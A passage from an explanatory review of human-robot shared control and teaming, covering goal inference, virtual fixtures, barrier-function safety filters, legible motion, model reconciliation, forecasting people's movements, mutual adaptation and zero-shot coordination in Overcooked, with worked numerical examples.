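When the cups are equally likely, the robot moves straight ahead and makes progress towards both. Once the probability of red passes 80%, it veers towards the red cup. It never has to pick one cup as the goal or choose a value for α. As long as the costs include collisions, hindsight optimization also avoids the vase problem, because it averages costs rather than commands, as blending does, and hitting the vase has a high cost whichever cup the person wants.

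The approximation ignores the value of information. It assumes that the robot will know the goal after the next half-second whatever it does, so an answer from the person has no value in the calculation, and asking always scores worse than waiting. For the same reason, the controller will never make a small movement to see how the person reacts. In reality, the robot may still be unsure when it reaches the point between the cups and have to guess, in which case a question at the start would have been worth the time.

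The formula also leaves out how much people value being in charge, unless the designer adds a penalty for taking control from them. In Javdani and colleagues' study, users finished faster and with less input with this approach than with a predict-then-blend controller, but some still disliked losing control.

### Limiting commands instead of guessing goals

A robot can also help without knowing what the person wants, by restricting movements that would be wrong for any goal or for a known task. Virtual fixtures, which Louis Rosenberg introduced in 1993, are software constraints that work like a ruler guiding a pencil. Some keep a tool on a path, while others keep it out of a forbidden region.

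To guide a surgeon's tool along a line, for instance, the software splits the commanded velocity into a part along the line and a part across it, and shrinks the second part:

u = u_along + k·u_across

If the surgeon's hand moves at 10 mm per second along the line and 4 mm per second across it, k = 0.25 reduces the sideways speed to 1 mm per second. At k = 0 the tool cannot leave the line, and at k = 1 the fixture has no effect. Hagenow and colleagues report that surgeons have used similar fixtures to guide a needle during suturing. The surgeon still decides how fast to go and when to stop. But somebody has to place the line correctly beforehand, because a stiff fixture in the wrong place holds the tool to the wrong path. Hagenow and colleagues also describe newer versions that adjust when the guidance is wrong or the person wants a different path.

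Safety filters need even less knowledge of the task. Guler and colleagues blend the two commands first and then correct the result, so that the arm keeps clear of obstacles even when blending has produced a bad command. Their filter uses a control barrier function, h, which is the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. The robot is safe as long as h is not negative. In its simplest form, the rule for each time step is

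change in h ≥ −γh

With γ = 0.5, a robot 10 cm from the margin may move at most 5 cm closer in the next step. At 2 cm it may move at most 1 cm closer, and at the margin it may not move any closer. The filter searches for a movement that satisfies this rule and follows the blended command closely and smoothly. Guler and colleagues apply the filter while the software calculates joint angles, because an elbow can hit a shelf even when the hand is clear.

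An older approach adds a penalty for being near obstacles to the other terms the robot's controller minimizes. The robot may then collide with an obstacle if the benefit of following the command closely outweighs the penalty. A barrier, in theory, rules out collisions. In Guler and colleagues' simulations, a robot arm reached through a shelf along a route designed to clip its edges. It averaged 44 collisions per run with no obstacle avoidance, 19 with a penalty and 17 with the barrier. Among moving obstacles, the averages were 13.4, 1.6 and 2.1, so the barrier did slightly worse than the penalty. The remaining contacts with the barrier were shorter and shallower, but the joints moved more jerkily.

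Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining contacts to how the filter performs its calculations. The mathematical guarantee applies to continuous time, but the controller moves in steps and treats curved constraints as straight within each step. It also ignores how fast the obstacles are moving. The guarantee therefore holds only under conditions that a cluttered kitchen may not meet.

A filter also evaluates only the next step, so in the vase example it could stop the arm in front of the vase without helping the person choose which side to pass it on. Because it doesn't estimate which cup the person wants, it can't steer the arm toward the wrong one, but it also can't help the person reach the right one sooner.

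*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) extends the idea to cases where engineers cannot model how the machine will respond. A program learns by trial and error to make the smallest changes to a pilot's commands that satisfy general constraints, without guessing where the pilot wants to go. It significantly improved the performance of human and simulated pilots in a moon-landing game and a drone-flying task. But because its corrections are learned, they lack the proof that a barrier function offers under ideal conditions.

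### Help from learned policies

In robotics, a policy is a rule that turns what the robot observes into an action. Many recent robots learn their policies from recorded human demonstrations. Hagenow and colleagues discuss 34 papers on such policies. They chose the papers as promising examples rather than through a systematic search, so the collection is better evidence of what researchers have tried than of what works reliably.

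Engineers first used these models to simplify the controls. An arm with seven joints is hard to steer with a joystick that moves in only two directions, so a model learns from demonstrations what a push in each direction should do. Near a cup, one direction might tilt the hand and the other might close it. In some versions, the effect of a push changes as the person's goal becomes clearer. This saves effort, but the person must know what the robot has inferred to predict what the joystick will do.

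Diffusion policies produce whole movements. During training, a program adds random noise to demonstrated movements and the policy learns to remove it. To act, the policy starts from noise and removes it step by step until a plausible movement remains. For shared control, it can instead start from the person's command with some noise added. Adding more noise lets the policy replace more of the command, so the amount of noise plays much the same role as α in blending.

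The result differs from an average, though. If the demonstrators passed the vase on both sides, cleaning up a command that leans left will usually produce a path to the left. The robot doesn't need a list of goals either, but it pulls the person towards what the demonstrators did, which is unhelpful when the person has a good reason to do something else. The repeated cleaning also takes time, so researchers have developed faster versions.

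A person can also steer a trained policy while it runs, without retraining it. Hagenow and colleagues describe inference-time policy steering, in which the person marks a point on the camera image, sketches a path or nudges the arm, and the software favours movements that fit this hint. A simple version would generate twenty possible movements and choose the one that ends nearest the mark. The robot may still go to the wrong object if the steering is weak, but strengthening it may lead the robot to attempt a movement unlike anything in its training.

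Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. Some accept only one instruction and carry it out, while newer systems let the person correct them as they move, for example by telling the arm to move further right. Speech is convenient for choosing a cup, but a joystick or a nudge is often better for showing exactly how far to tilt it. Hagenow and colleagues judge that robots using these models are still brittle, so it matters whether the robot can detect when it needs help.

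### Asking for help when uncertain

Designers of traded control have long had to decide when control should pass between the robot and the human. Some fix the handover points in advance. For example, a surgical robot may return control at every suture, even though it seldom needs help there. Others have the robot request help when it has strayed from its path, failed to find a good plan or estimated a low chance of success.

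An obvious way to estimate a learned policy's uncertainty is from its own output. Many vision-language-action models build a movement from tokens, which are small coded units, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Hagenow and colleagues report a method that uses uncertainty about these tokens to trigger a request for help. For diffusion policies, researchers have tried measuring how much the possible movements vary, or how poorly the policy reconstructs the movement when it removes noise.

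None of these signals directly measures the chance of failure. A policy may split its probability evenly between passing the vase on the left and on the right when both are fine, and asking for help would then waste the person's time. If the same split is between the red cup and the blue one, the robot should ask. It is worse for the robot to fail without asking, which can happen in unfamiliar surroundings when it gives one action a very high probability because the scene superficially resembles its training data. The robot can also be right about which action a demonstrator would have chosen and still drop the cup because the handle is wet.

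Even a fairly good signal produces many unnecessary requests when failures are rare. Suppose a robot attempts 200 grasps and would fail at 10 of them. Its signal detects 80% of the coming failures but also goes off before 10% of the successful grasps. The person receives 8 justified requests and 19 unnecessary ones, and 2 failures come without warning. Lowering the threshold would catch more failures but interrupt the person more often, and someone who has answered many unnecessary requests may stop checking carefully.

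To set the threshold well, engineers need to know how often the robot fails at each level of the signal. They can measure this on tasks they have already tried, but the figures may not hold for a new kitchen or a new tool. Hagenow and colleagues want future models to include requests for help and calibrated confidence. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the robot's actual success rate, so that a robot reporting 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. A robot that is calibrated on familiar tasks may still be miscalibrated on unfamiliar ones, where it most needs to ask for help.

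The person cannot always make up for a poor signal. In *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming*, Matsumoto and Riek (2022) point out that people also find it hard to recognize gaps in their own knowledge. In their example, a factory robot holds up a part while a worker attaches something underneath. A new model of the product slightly changes the part where the robot grips it. Most people could adapt, so the worker reasonably assumes that the robot can too, but it may no longer be able to hold the part.

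## Mathematical models of mutual predictability

A factory worker may wrongly expect a robot to hold a new part, and a robot may fail to predict that someone will swerve round a puddle its camera missed. Engineers have written models for both kinds of prediction. Some help a robot estimate what people will conclude from its behaviour and choose behaviour that they will understand. Others help it forecast what people will do next.

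### Predictable and legible motion

Suppose a person and a robot are clearing a red cup and a blue cup off a table. The robot reaches first, and the person wants to take the cup that the robot leaves.

Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish inferring a person's goal from their actions from predicting their actions when the goal is known. Someone who sees a colleague pour beans into a grinder infers that the colleague wants coffee, while someone who already knows about the coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. Legible motion supports the first inference by letting an observer who does not know the robot's goal infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion supports the second by matching what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The two can differ, as in handwriting, where people scribble in a diary, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when somebody else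 has to read the note.

To score predictability, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement, and they reuse the path costs from goal inference:

predictability = exp(−cost)

If the direct path to the red cup has a cost of 4 and a path that curves away from the blue cup has a cost of 5, their scores are 0.018 and 0.007. An observer who knows that the robot wants the red cup is therefore more likely to expect the direct path.

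The legibility score reuses the goal-inference formula from shared control, except that the person now watches the robot. At each moment, the formula gives the probability that the observer would assign to the true goal. The score is a weighted average of these probabilities, and early moments count for more because an early answer is more useful:

legibility = Σ weight × P(true goal | path so far) / Σ weight

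Here are the two paths at three moments, with made-up probabilities for the red cup.

| Moment | Weight | Direct path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Late | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Legibility | | 0.60 | 0.81 |

For the direct path, the calculation is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.60. The curved path is more legible but less predictable. The two properties conflict because the cups are close together. The first half of the direct path to the red cup is also a good way to reach the blue one, so the observer has to wait to see which cup the robot is reaching for. Curving away from the blue cup makes it an unlikely target from the start.

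If the cups stood at opposite ends of the table, the direct path would be both predictable and legible. The direct path is also the most legible when the robot reaches for the middle of three cups in a row, because a curve to either side would point to a neighbour. The closer together the cups are, the more the robot has to exaggerate its movement to make its goal clear. Animators exaggerate for the same reason, but the robot's exaggeration resulted from maximising the score, without Dragan and Srinivasa programming it explicitly.

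An online experiment tested the two scores on 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human actor. People who saw the legible paths tended to identify the goal correctly sooner. The predictable paths matched viewers' expectations better for the dot and the actor, but not for HERB. The effects were small, with the choice of path explaining about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

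### Why exaggeration needs a limit

A robot that maximises only legibility can move absurdly. Dragan and Srinivasa prove in *Generating Legible Motion* that in some scenes with two goals, bending the path further away from the wrong goal always raises the score. In the cup example, a path that swings out past the edge of the table might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99, and it would then score 0.94 however long it took.

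The formula goes wrong because it divides all the probability between the two cups. A real observer could also think that a very strange movement means the robot is broken or is reaching for neither cup. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore maximise legibility only among paths whose cost stays below a limit. They call this set of paths a trust region because they trust their model of the observer within it.

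To find a good limit on exaggeration, they tried seven, from zero, which allowed none, to a very high 320. They asked people to stop a slow video of the dot as soon as they knew its goal, and analysed 297 answers. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40. Contrary to the prediction, it didn't fall significantly after that, even at 320. But at 320, people tended to answer either at once or only near the end, so the measure could have missed confusion in between.

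In a follow-up, Dragan and Srinivasa had 90 people answer at the halfway point. Viewers were more confident with a limit of 40 than with 320, and at 320 they were also more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The value of 40 applies only to one dot in one scene, so a designer has to find a new limit for each robot and task, and perhaps for each observer.

Later researchers have made the amount of exaggeration adjustable. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a system that generates movements at any requested level of legibility. Its designers found it impractical to obtain the observer's real inference, so they approximated it from positions alone, ignoring speed. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier learned method for ignoring how ambiguous the scene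 was and for needing manual tuning. A robot using that method might exaggerate its movements just as much when there is only one cup on the table as when there are several.

### Following expectations or explaining the difference

People also form expectations about a robot's whole plan, such as which route it will take or which room it will search first. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) discusses methods that make plans legible by choosing actions that reveal the goal when the robot has no other way to communicate it. More often, though, the person knows the goal but does not understand why the robot is pursuing it in an unusual way.

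A robot's behavior is usually hard to predict because the robot's model of the task differs from the person's. A plan that is best according to the robot's model may look foolish to the person. Chakraborti and colleagues describe two remedies. In explicable planning, the robot does something close to what the person expects, even if this is less efficient. In model reconciliation, the robot follows the plan that is best in its own model and corrects the person's beliefs that make the plan look wrong.

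*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the second remedy with a mobile robot called Fetch. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. Its torso drops automatically when it tucks in its arm, and without these steps it could topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees no reason for Fetch to tuck in its arm. Once the person accepts a single correction, that Fetch can drive only with its arm tucked in, the robot's plan is the best one in the person's model too.

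The program finds such corrections by starting with the person's model and changing one fact at a time to match the robot's model. After each change, it checks whether the robot's plan is now the best available. It looks for the smallest set of changes that works, because people struggle with long explanations.

However, learning another fact can undo a short explanation. Suppose the person later learns that Fetch must lower its torso before driving, but not that tucking does this automatically. The plan would then seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. Here, a monotonic explanation would be longer because it would also have to mention that tucking lowers the torso.

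A robot can also weigh the two remedies against each other. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose the plan and explanation that minimise

explanation cost + weight × (plan cost − cost of the best plan)

Suppose a commander outside a damaged building expects a robot to take the main corridor, where it would have to move slowly over rubble at a cost of 18. A detour through a collapsed wall, which is missing from the commander's map, has a cost of 12. Explaining the detour adds 2 when the commander is free and 7 when the commander is busy, for a total of 14 or 19. The detour therefore has the lower total when the commander is free, and the corridor has the lower total when the commander is busy. With a weight of 1, the formula gives the same ranking.

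| Choice | Route | Explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected route | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Detour, commander free | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Detour, commander busy | 12 | 7 | 19 |

The robot should take the detour and explain it if the commander is free, but follow the expected route if the commander is busy. The decision changes when the penalty for explaining exceeds 6, the amount that the detour saves.

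This calculation covers a single trip. If the robot makes the trip twice, one explanation and two detours add up to 31 even when the commander is busy, compared with 36 for two trips along the corridor. A robot that plans one trip at a time would wrongly choose the corridor both times. The formula also leaves out the harm from beliefs the robot does not correct. For example, a commander with the old map may send a firefighter over the same rubble.

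Chakraborti and colleagues tested the trade-off in a map game. The 27 players judged whether a robot's route was the best one and could give up a few points for an explanation. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that matched the player's own map needed no corrections, and so no explanation, but their cost was 16, nearly three times that of the best plans.

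Even then, players asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to scoring that rewarded caution and partly to the effort of working out the best route. Some players were much more cautious than others, so a robot may need a different balance for each partner.

Computing time is another obstacle, because the program must solve a new planning problem for every version of the person's model it considers. For one problem about a robot bartender, the search took 19 seconds when the two models differed in two facts and 93 minutes when they differed in ten. A rescue team cannot wait that long, so the robot would need a faster approximation.

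The number of corrections is also a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to follow. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, argue that the order of the corrections matters. In their example, Amy wants to go shopping with Monica, which has a cost of 5, or 1 if they have a car and dry weather. Going to the park instead has a cost of 10, or 9 with the car and dry weather. If Monica first says that her car is ready and the rain will stop, the cost of Amy's best plan falls from 5 to 1. It then rises to 9 when Monica adds that the shops are closed for a holiday, for a total change of 12. If Monica mentions the holiday first, the cost goes from 5 to 10 to 9, for a total change of 6.

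Zhang and Zakershahrak expect smaller changes to take less mental effort, but they left testing this with people for later. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) raises the possibility that robots can make the same trade-off between action and speech with legibility. The robot at the table could say that it will take the red cup, rather than swing its arm wide to show this. Speaking saves the extra movement, provided the person can hear the robot and isn't already listening to someone else.

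### Forecasting a person's movements

Many robots predict people's movements with the same noisy-rationality model that shared controllers use to infer goals. β again sets how strongly the person is assumed to favour efficient movements. The robot applies the model step by step to map where the person may be after one second, two seconds and so on, then plans a path that avoids the likely places.

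The forecast fails when the person is responding to something the model leaves out. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, describe a small drone that shares a room with a person walking to a known spot. The person walks round a coffee spill that the drone does not detect. With β fixed at a high value, the drone keeps predicting that the person will return to the straight line, and flies dangerously close to them. With β fixed at a low value, it treats almost any movement as possible and makes large, slow detours.

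Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model and update it after every step. A low β usually means that the person is irrational, but somebody who avoids spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, even if the model didn't predict it. In the simplified example below, the robot considers two settings. The confident setting gives the person a 90% chance of stepping forward and a 5% chance each of stepping left or right. The unsure setting gives each direction a one-third chance. The robot starts with an 80% probability that the confident setting is right, and the person then steps left twice.

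| | Probability of confident setting | Forecast: forward | Forecast: left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 79% | 11% |
| After one step left | 38% | 55% | 23% |
| After two steps left | 8% | 38% | 31% |

After two surprises, the forecast is nearly even, so the drone leaves more space on both sides. It does this without learning about the coffee. Fisac and colleagues' software uses about ten values of β and gives older steps less weight, so confidence can recover when the person walks predictably again.

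Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any point on a path where the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 1%. It also adds a margin for the furthest the drone could drift from its planned path. The resulting guarantee depends on the model of the person, and on using the risk at the most dangerous moment instead of adding up the risk over the whole path. If a path had five moments with a 1% risk each, the total could be nearly 5%, but the planner would count it as 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on the drone to replan as it gets new information.

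To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the room. When the drone's model was complete, updating β made little difference. With the coffee spill, the drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the drone got closer to the person under both fixed settings. When people walked to a destination that the drone did not know, it kept a similar distance under all three methods, but updating β saved several seconds.

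The people in a recording cannot react to the drone, and the model assumes that they wouldn't react even if it were there. This may be reasonable for a small drone that has to keep out of everyone's way. It is less reasonable at a workbench, where a worker's next reach depends on what the robot arm is doing.

*PrediFlow* (2025) describes a system that predicts the movements of workers who take products apart alongside a robot. It makes an initial prediction, then corrects it to account for the robot's own motion. This made the predictions significantly more accurate on recorded data. But the data came from a single custom dataset, and the robot does not yet use the predictions to plan, so the results do not show whether workers would be safer or faster.

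Process Online's *Monash research explores safer, smarter human-robot teamwork* (2026) summarises a review of prediction methods for factories. Some methods start from rules about physical motion, others learn from sensor data, and hybrids do both. The reviewers favour hybrids, but say the field lacks standard datasets and takes too little account of workload, trust and differences between people. Yunlong Tang, one of the reviewers, said in iStart's *Monash tackles prediction gap stalling Industry 5.0* that robots still cannot reliably anticipate what people will do next. Tang considers this a bigger barrier for industry than the robots' power or speed.

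### When both sides adapt

A robot that learns its partner's habits should predict that partner better, but its own behavior may become harder to predict, as Klein and colleagues warned in 2004. The difficulty grows when the robot and its partner change at the same time, a process that *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* calls co-adaptation.

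Two partners who both readily adapt to each other can coordinate worse than a pair in which only one adapts. Suppose a person and a robot have to turn a table to get it through a door, and they start by turning it in opposite directions. After each failed attempt, the person switches to the robot's direction with probability 0.9. If the robot never switches, they agree on the next attempt 90% of the time. If the robot also switches with probability 0.9, they agree only 18% of the time, because they usually both switch and are again turning the table in opposite directions.

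The same problem can develop slowly. A worker gets used to a robot that always hands over the screwdriver from the right. Meanwhile, the robot learns from the worker's movements that the left would be quicker, and changes sides. The new position may be better, but the worker still reaches to the right.

Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, review several ways to divide adaptation between person and robot. The robot can do all the adapting by adopting the person's preferences as its own goal. It can learn these preferences through cross-training, in which person and robot swap jobs in a simulated task so that the person can show the robot how they would like its job done. Cross-training takes many rounds when the task is complicated, so the robot can instead work out which of a few common styles the person follows.

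Alternatively, the person can adapt to the robot, which makes sense when the robot has information the person lacks. In one model, the robot may fail on purpose to teach the person which actions work.

The mutual adaptation model lets the robot decide between leading and following. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, apply it to a person who steers a robot arm towards the left of two bottles. The robot has reason to prefer the right one, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. The model gives each person an adaptability, the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal once they recognise it. It assumes that people judge this goal only from the robot's last few movements, because their memory is limited.

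The robot receives a reward for reaching a bottle and a penalty for each step on which it seems to be pursuing a different goal from the person. The penalty represents the trust the robot may lose. Without it, a robot in shared control would always go to the right bottle and ignore the joystick, since only the robot moves the arm. A robot that carries a table with a person needs no such penalty, because the table does not move while they disagree.

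In a simplified example, the right bottle is worth 12, the left is worth 6, and each step of disagreement subtracts 2 from the total. The arm is five steps away and can change direction without an extra penalty. The person is equally likely to be completely stubborn or adaptable, and an adaptable person has a 0.8 chance of switching after each step.

| Robot's strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
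| Follow the person at once | 6 |
| Head for the right bottle regardless | 5.75 |
| Try the right bottle for one step, then follow unless the person switches | 6.4 |

The third strategy incurs a penalty of 2 on the first step. The person then switches 40% of the time, which gives 12, and otherwise the robot accepts 6. If the person does not switch, the probability that they are adaptable drops from 50% to 17%, so a second attempt is not worth the penalty. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' own example, the robot starts more gently, moving straight ahead between the bottles and watching whether the person keeps pushing left.

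This partly addresses the adaptation problem. The robot doesn't change its plan at every disagreement, but it yields once it has evidence that the person won't follow. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the approach with people and found that teams performed better than when the robot simply followed its partner.

The robot's reward does not measure how well the person can predict the robot. The same push on the joystick may produce different movements for two people, or for one person on different days, because the robot's response depends on its estimate of the person's adaptability, which the person cannot see. The model also assumes that the robot knows which bottle is better. If it is wrong, it will steer the most adaptable people toward the worse bottle, while still giving way to stubborn people.

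Showing people what the robot has inferred about them can reduce the confusion. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses legible motion to show the goal the robot has inferred for the person, since in shared control the robot has no goal of its own to reveal. The robot also varies how much control it takes, to indicate how confident it is. If the arm moves clearly towards the wrong cup but takes little control, the person can see the mistake and correct it early.

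### What the models assume about people

Researchers have checked some of these models' assumptions about people, with mixed results. The study of HERB tested whether people share one idea of efficient movement. When the predictable path failed to match viewers' expectations, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object. All five described different paths or gave different reasons, so no single cost function could have made HERB predictable to all of them. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above.

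A robot could learn what each observer expects, or people could get used to the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa report that familiarity helps with natural-looking motion but has severe limits. Familiarity could also create a new problem, because someone who has worked for months with a robot that exaggerates its motion may come to expect a curved reach and be surprised by a direct one, which the formula treats as normal.

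The basic legibility score also assumes that the observer is watching. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that distraction changes the effects of legible motion when people pass a robot in a hallway. A team may also include several observers, and a trajectory that is clear from one position may be hard to make out from another. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends the original model to multiple observers.

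Model reconciliation makes more demanding assumptions. The basic method requires an accurate copy of the person's beliefs, and it assumes that the person can find the best plan as well as the computer can. The players who asked for explanations of routes that were already the best on their own maps are evidence against the second assumption. The first is also hard to meet. Chakraborti and colleagues call learning a person's beliefs perhaps the hardest challenge in teaming, because a robot cannot observe them directly and must infer them over repeated interactions. If its copy is wrong, the robot may correct a mistake the person never made and leave the real one in place.

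Mutual adaptation rests on assumptions that are harder to check. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) still cites the limited-memory model as a guide to how people and robots adjust to each other. That model assumes people judge a robot by its last few movements. Better team performance would not prove this, because other models of memory could lead the robot to make the same choices. A person's willingness to switch probably also depends on whether the robot's last suggestion was good. The equations allow adaptability to change as the robot acts, but a designer has to supply the rule for that change.

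Most of these models also assume that one side does not react to the other. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model the observer only watches, and in Fisac and colleagues' model the person ignores the drone. In practice, a person sharing a table with a robot moves while the robot is still reaching. If the robot curves to the right to show that it is reaching for the red cup, the person may think that it is making room for them and reach for the same cup. The robot then has to work out whether the person misread the curve or wanted the red cup all along.

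## Simulations of robots working with unfamiliar partners

In a simulation, a robot and its partner can react to each other, and nobody gets hurt if they reach for the same cup. Researchers can also replay exactly the same situation with another partner, which they cannot do with a person who remembers the last attempt. Trials are also quick. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained each of their computer players for 3 billion steps of a cooking game. This would take 19 years of non-stop play at five steps a second, a pace that people can keep up with, but their simulator can run that many steps in about five hours.

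Researchers call such a player an agent. They usually test it with a partner it has never met, and they call this test zero-shot coordination because the agent gets no practice with that partner.

### From rescue maps to simulated homes

A microworld is a simplified version of a job that keeps the decisions and leaves out most of the physics. In a search-and-rescue microworld, players move around a floor plan, look for victims and clear obstacles, while the researchers control what each player can see. Chakraborti and colleagues' rescue scenario would need little change to become one. One player would know where the medical kit is, and the other would know where the victim is. Researchers can use a microworld to study how partners share information, but not to measure how long a real rescue would take, because they decide how long tasks such as moving a heavy object take.

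Most research on unfamiliar partners uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers on it. Two cooks share a small kitchen seen from above. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, then put it in a dish and deliver it. Both cooks receive the same reward.

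The five standard kitchens make cooperation hard in different ways. In Cramped Room, the cooks get in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. In Coordination Ring, the cooks work well together only if both go round in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them round it.

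Simulated households are closer to a robot's work. Agents search several rooms, open cupboards and carry objects, and they follow instructions in ordinary language.

### Why practice with copies fails

In self-play, an agent practises only with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games such as Go, because an opponent who plays worse than expected is easier to beat. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games. When the other player makes a mistake, the agent gets 7 points instead of the expected 3 in the competitive game, but 1 point instead of the expected 8 in the cooperative game.

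Copies of one agent also settle on private conventions. Two cooks who meet head-on can pass on the left or on the right, and either works if both choose the same side. The copies choose one side by chance and then have no reason to try the other. If a kitchen involves five such choices, two agents that learned separately would agree on all five in only one pairing out of 32.

Carroll and colleagues were the first to show clearly that this matters with people. For each kitchen, they recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people and divided the games into two halves. They trained a program on each half to imitate the players. They used one program as a practice partner for a new agent and kept the other as a stand-in for a person in the tests.

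Agents trained by self-play scored very well with their own copies but much worse with the human stand-in, where they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated a person. Agents that had trained together as a population had the same problem. The agent that had practised with an imitation of a person did far better with the stand-in.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with an imitated person scored higher than the others in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around their partners' habits, which the simulated stand-in could not do. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for its soup while their human partners filled the bottom one. In Coordination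 Ring, the self-play agents kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

### Strange partners or strange situations

A self-play agent may fail because its conventions clash with its partner's, or because its partner creates a situation it has never seen, even if the two agree on the plan. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that unfamiliar situations account for much of the problem.

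The researchers trained ten agents separately by self-play, in which each agent practises only with copies of itself, and then paired the agents with one another. They repeated this with ten agents that also trained by self-play, but started each practice game from a situation that had come up when separately trained agents played together. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | Self-play agent with its copy | Self-play agents paired with strangers | Paired with strangers after varied starts |
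|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Varied starts recovered most of the lost points in three of the five kitchens, although the agents had never practised with a stranger. In the other two, there was no problem to solve. Gessler and colleagues also played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. When a person left plates on several counters, some agents stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

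Conventions still matter, though. Varied starts also raised the agents' scores with their own copies, to 269 in Coordination Ring and 184 in Counter Circuit, which was still 71 and 44 points more than they scored with strangers. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is a poor test of coordination, and they have built a harder version that hides the recipe from some players and limits how far they can see. Partners therefore have to inform each other through their actions, and agents that have only seen many situations do not coordinate well.

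Either failure is serious for a robot in a real kitchen. The remedy is practising with more kinds of partner for one and in more kinds of kitchen for the other.

### More partners, more kitchens or both

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried training an agent with more partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, starts by training 32 agents separately through self-play. Saving each one at the start, halfway and at the end of its training gives 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. A new agent then practises with all of them. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

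Practising with the beginners in this group greatly improved the agent's performance. When paired with a human stand-in, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 for a version that had practised only with fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the two versions averaged 8.6 and 1.0. Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different agents. The fictitious co-play agent again scored highest, ahead of one trained with a model that imitated people, and people preferred it as a partner.

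However, all 96 partners learned to maximise the same score, which does not cover everything a person may want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks with tomatoes instead. A fictitious co-play agent added onions to the tomatoes anyway, which made the soup worthless.

Jha and colleagues still trained their agent through self-play, but varied the kitchen using a program that can generate about 10^17 layouts. The agent coordinated better with unfamiliar partners than agents that had trained in the test kitchen itself. In 100 new kitchens, the two agents designed for unfamiliar partners but trained in a single kitchen scored zero.

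Zhang and colleagues combined the two remedies. Their agent practises in varied kitchens with partners at different stages of training. It also learns to predict what the game will look like one step later, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner. In one situation, the agent put its last onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled. If the partner was a beginner, it walked to the other pot so that the team would finish at least one soup.

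In a study with 73 people in two of the standard kitchens, this agent scored higher than the five others, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had. Its practice partners were no more varied on average than those of three competing methods, by Zhang and colleagues' own measure, so the amount of variety among partners cannot explain the result.

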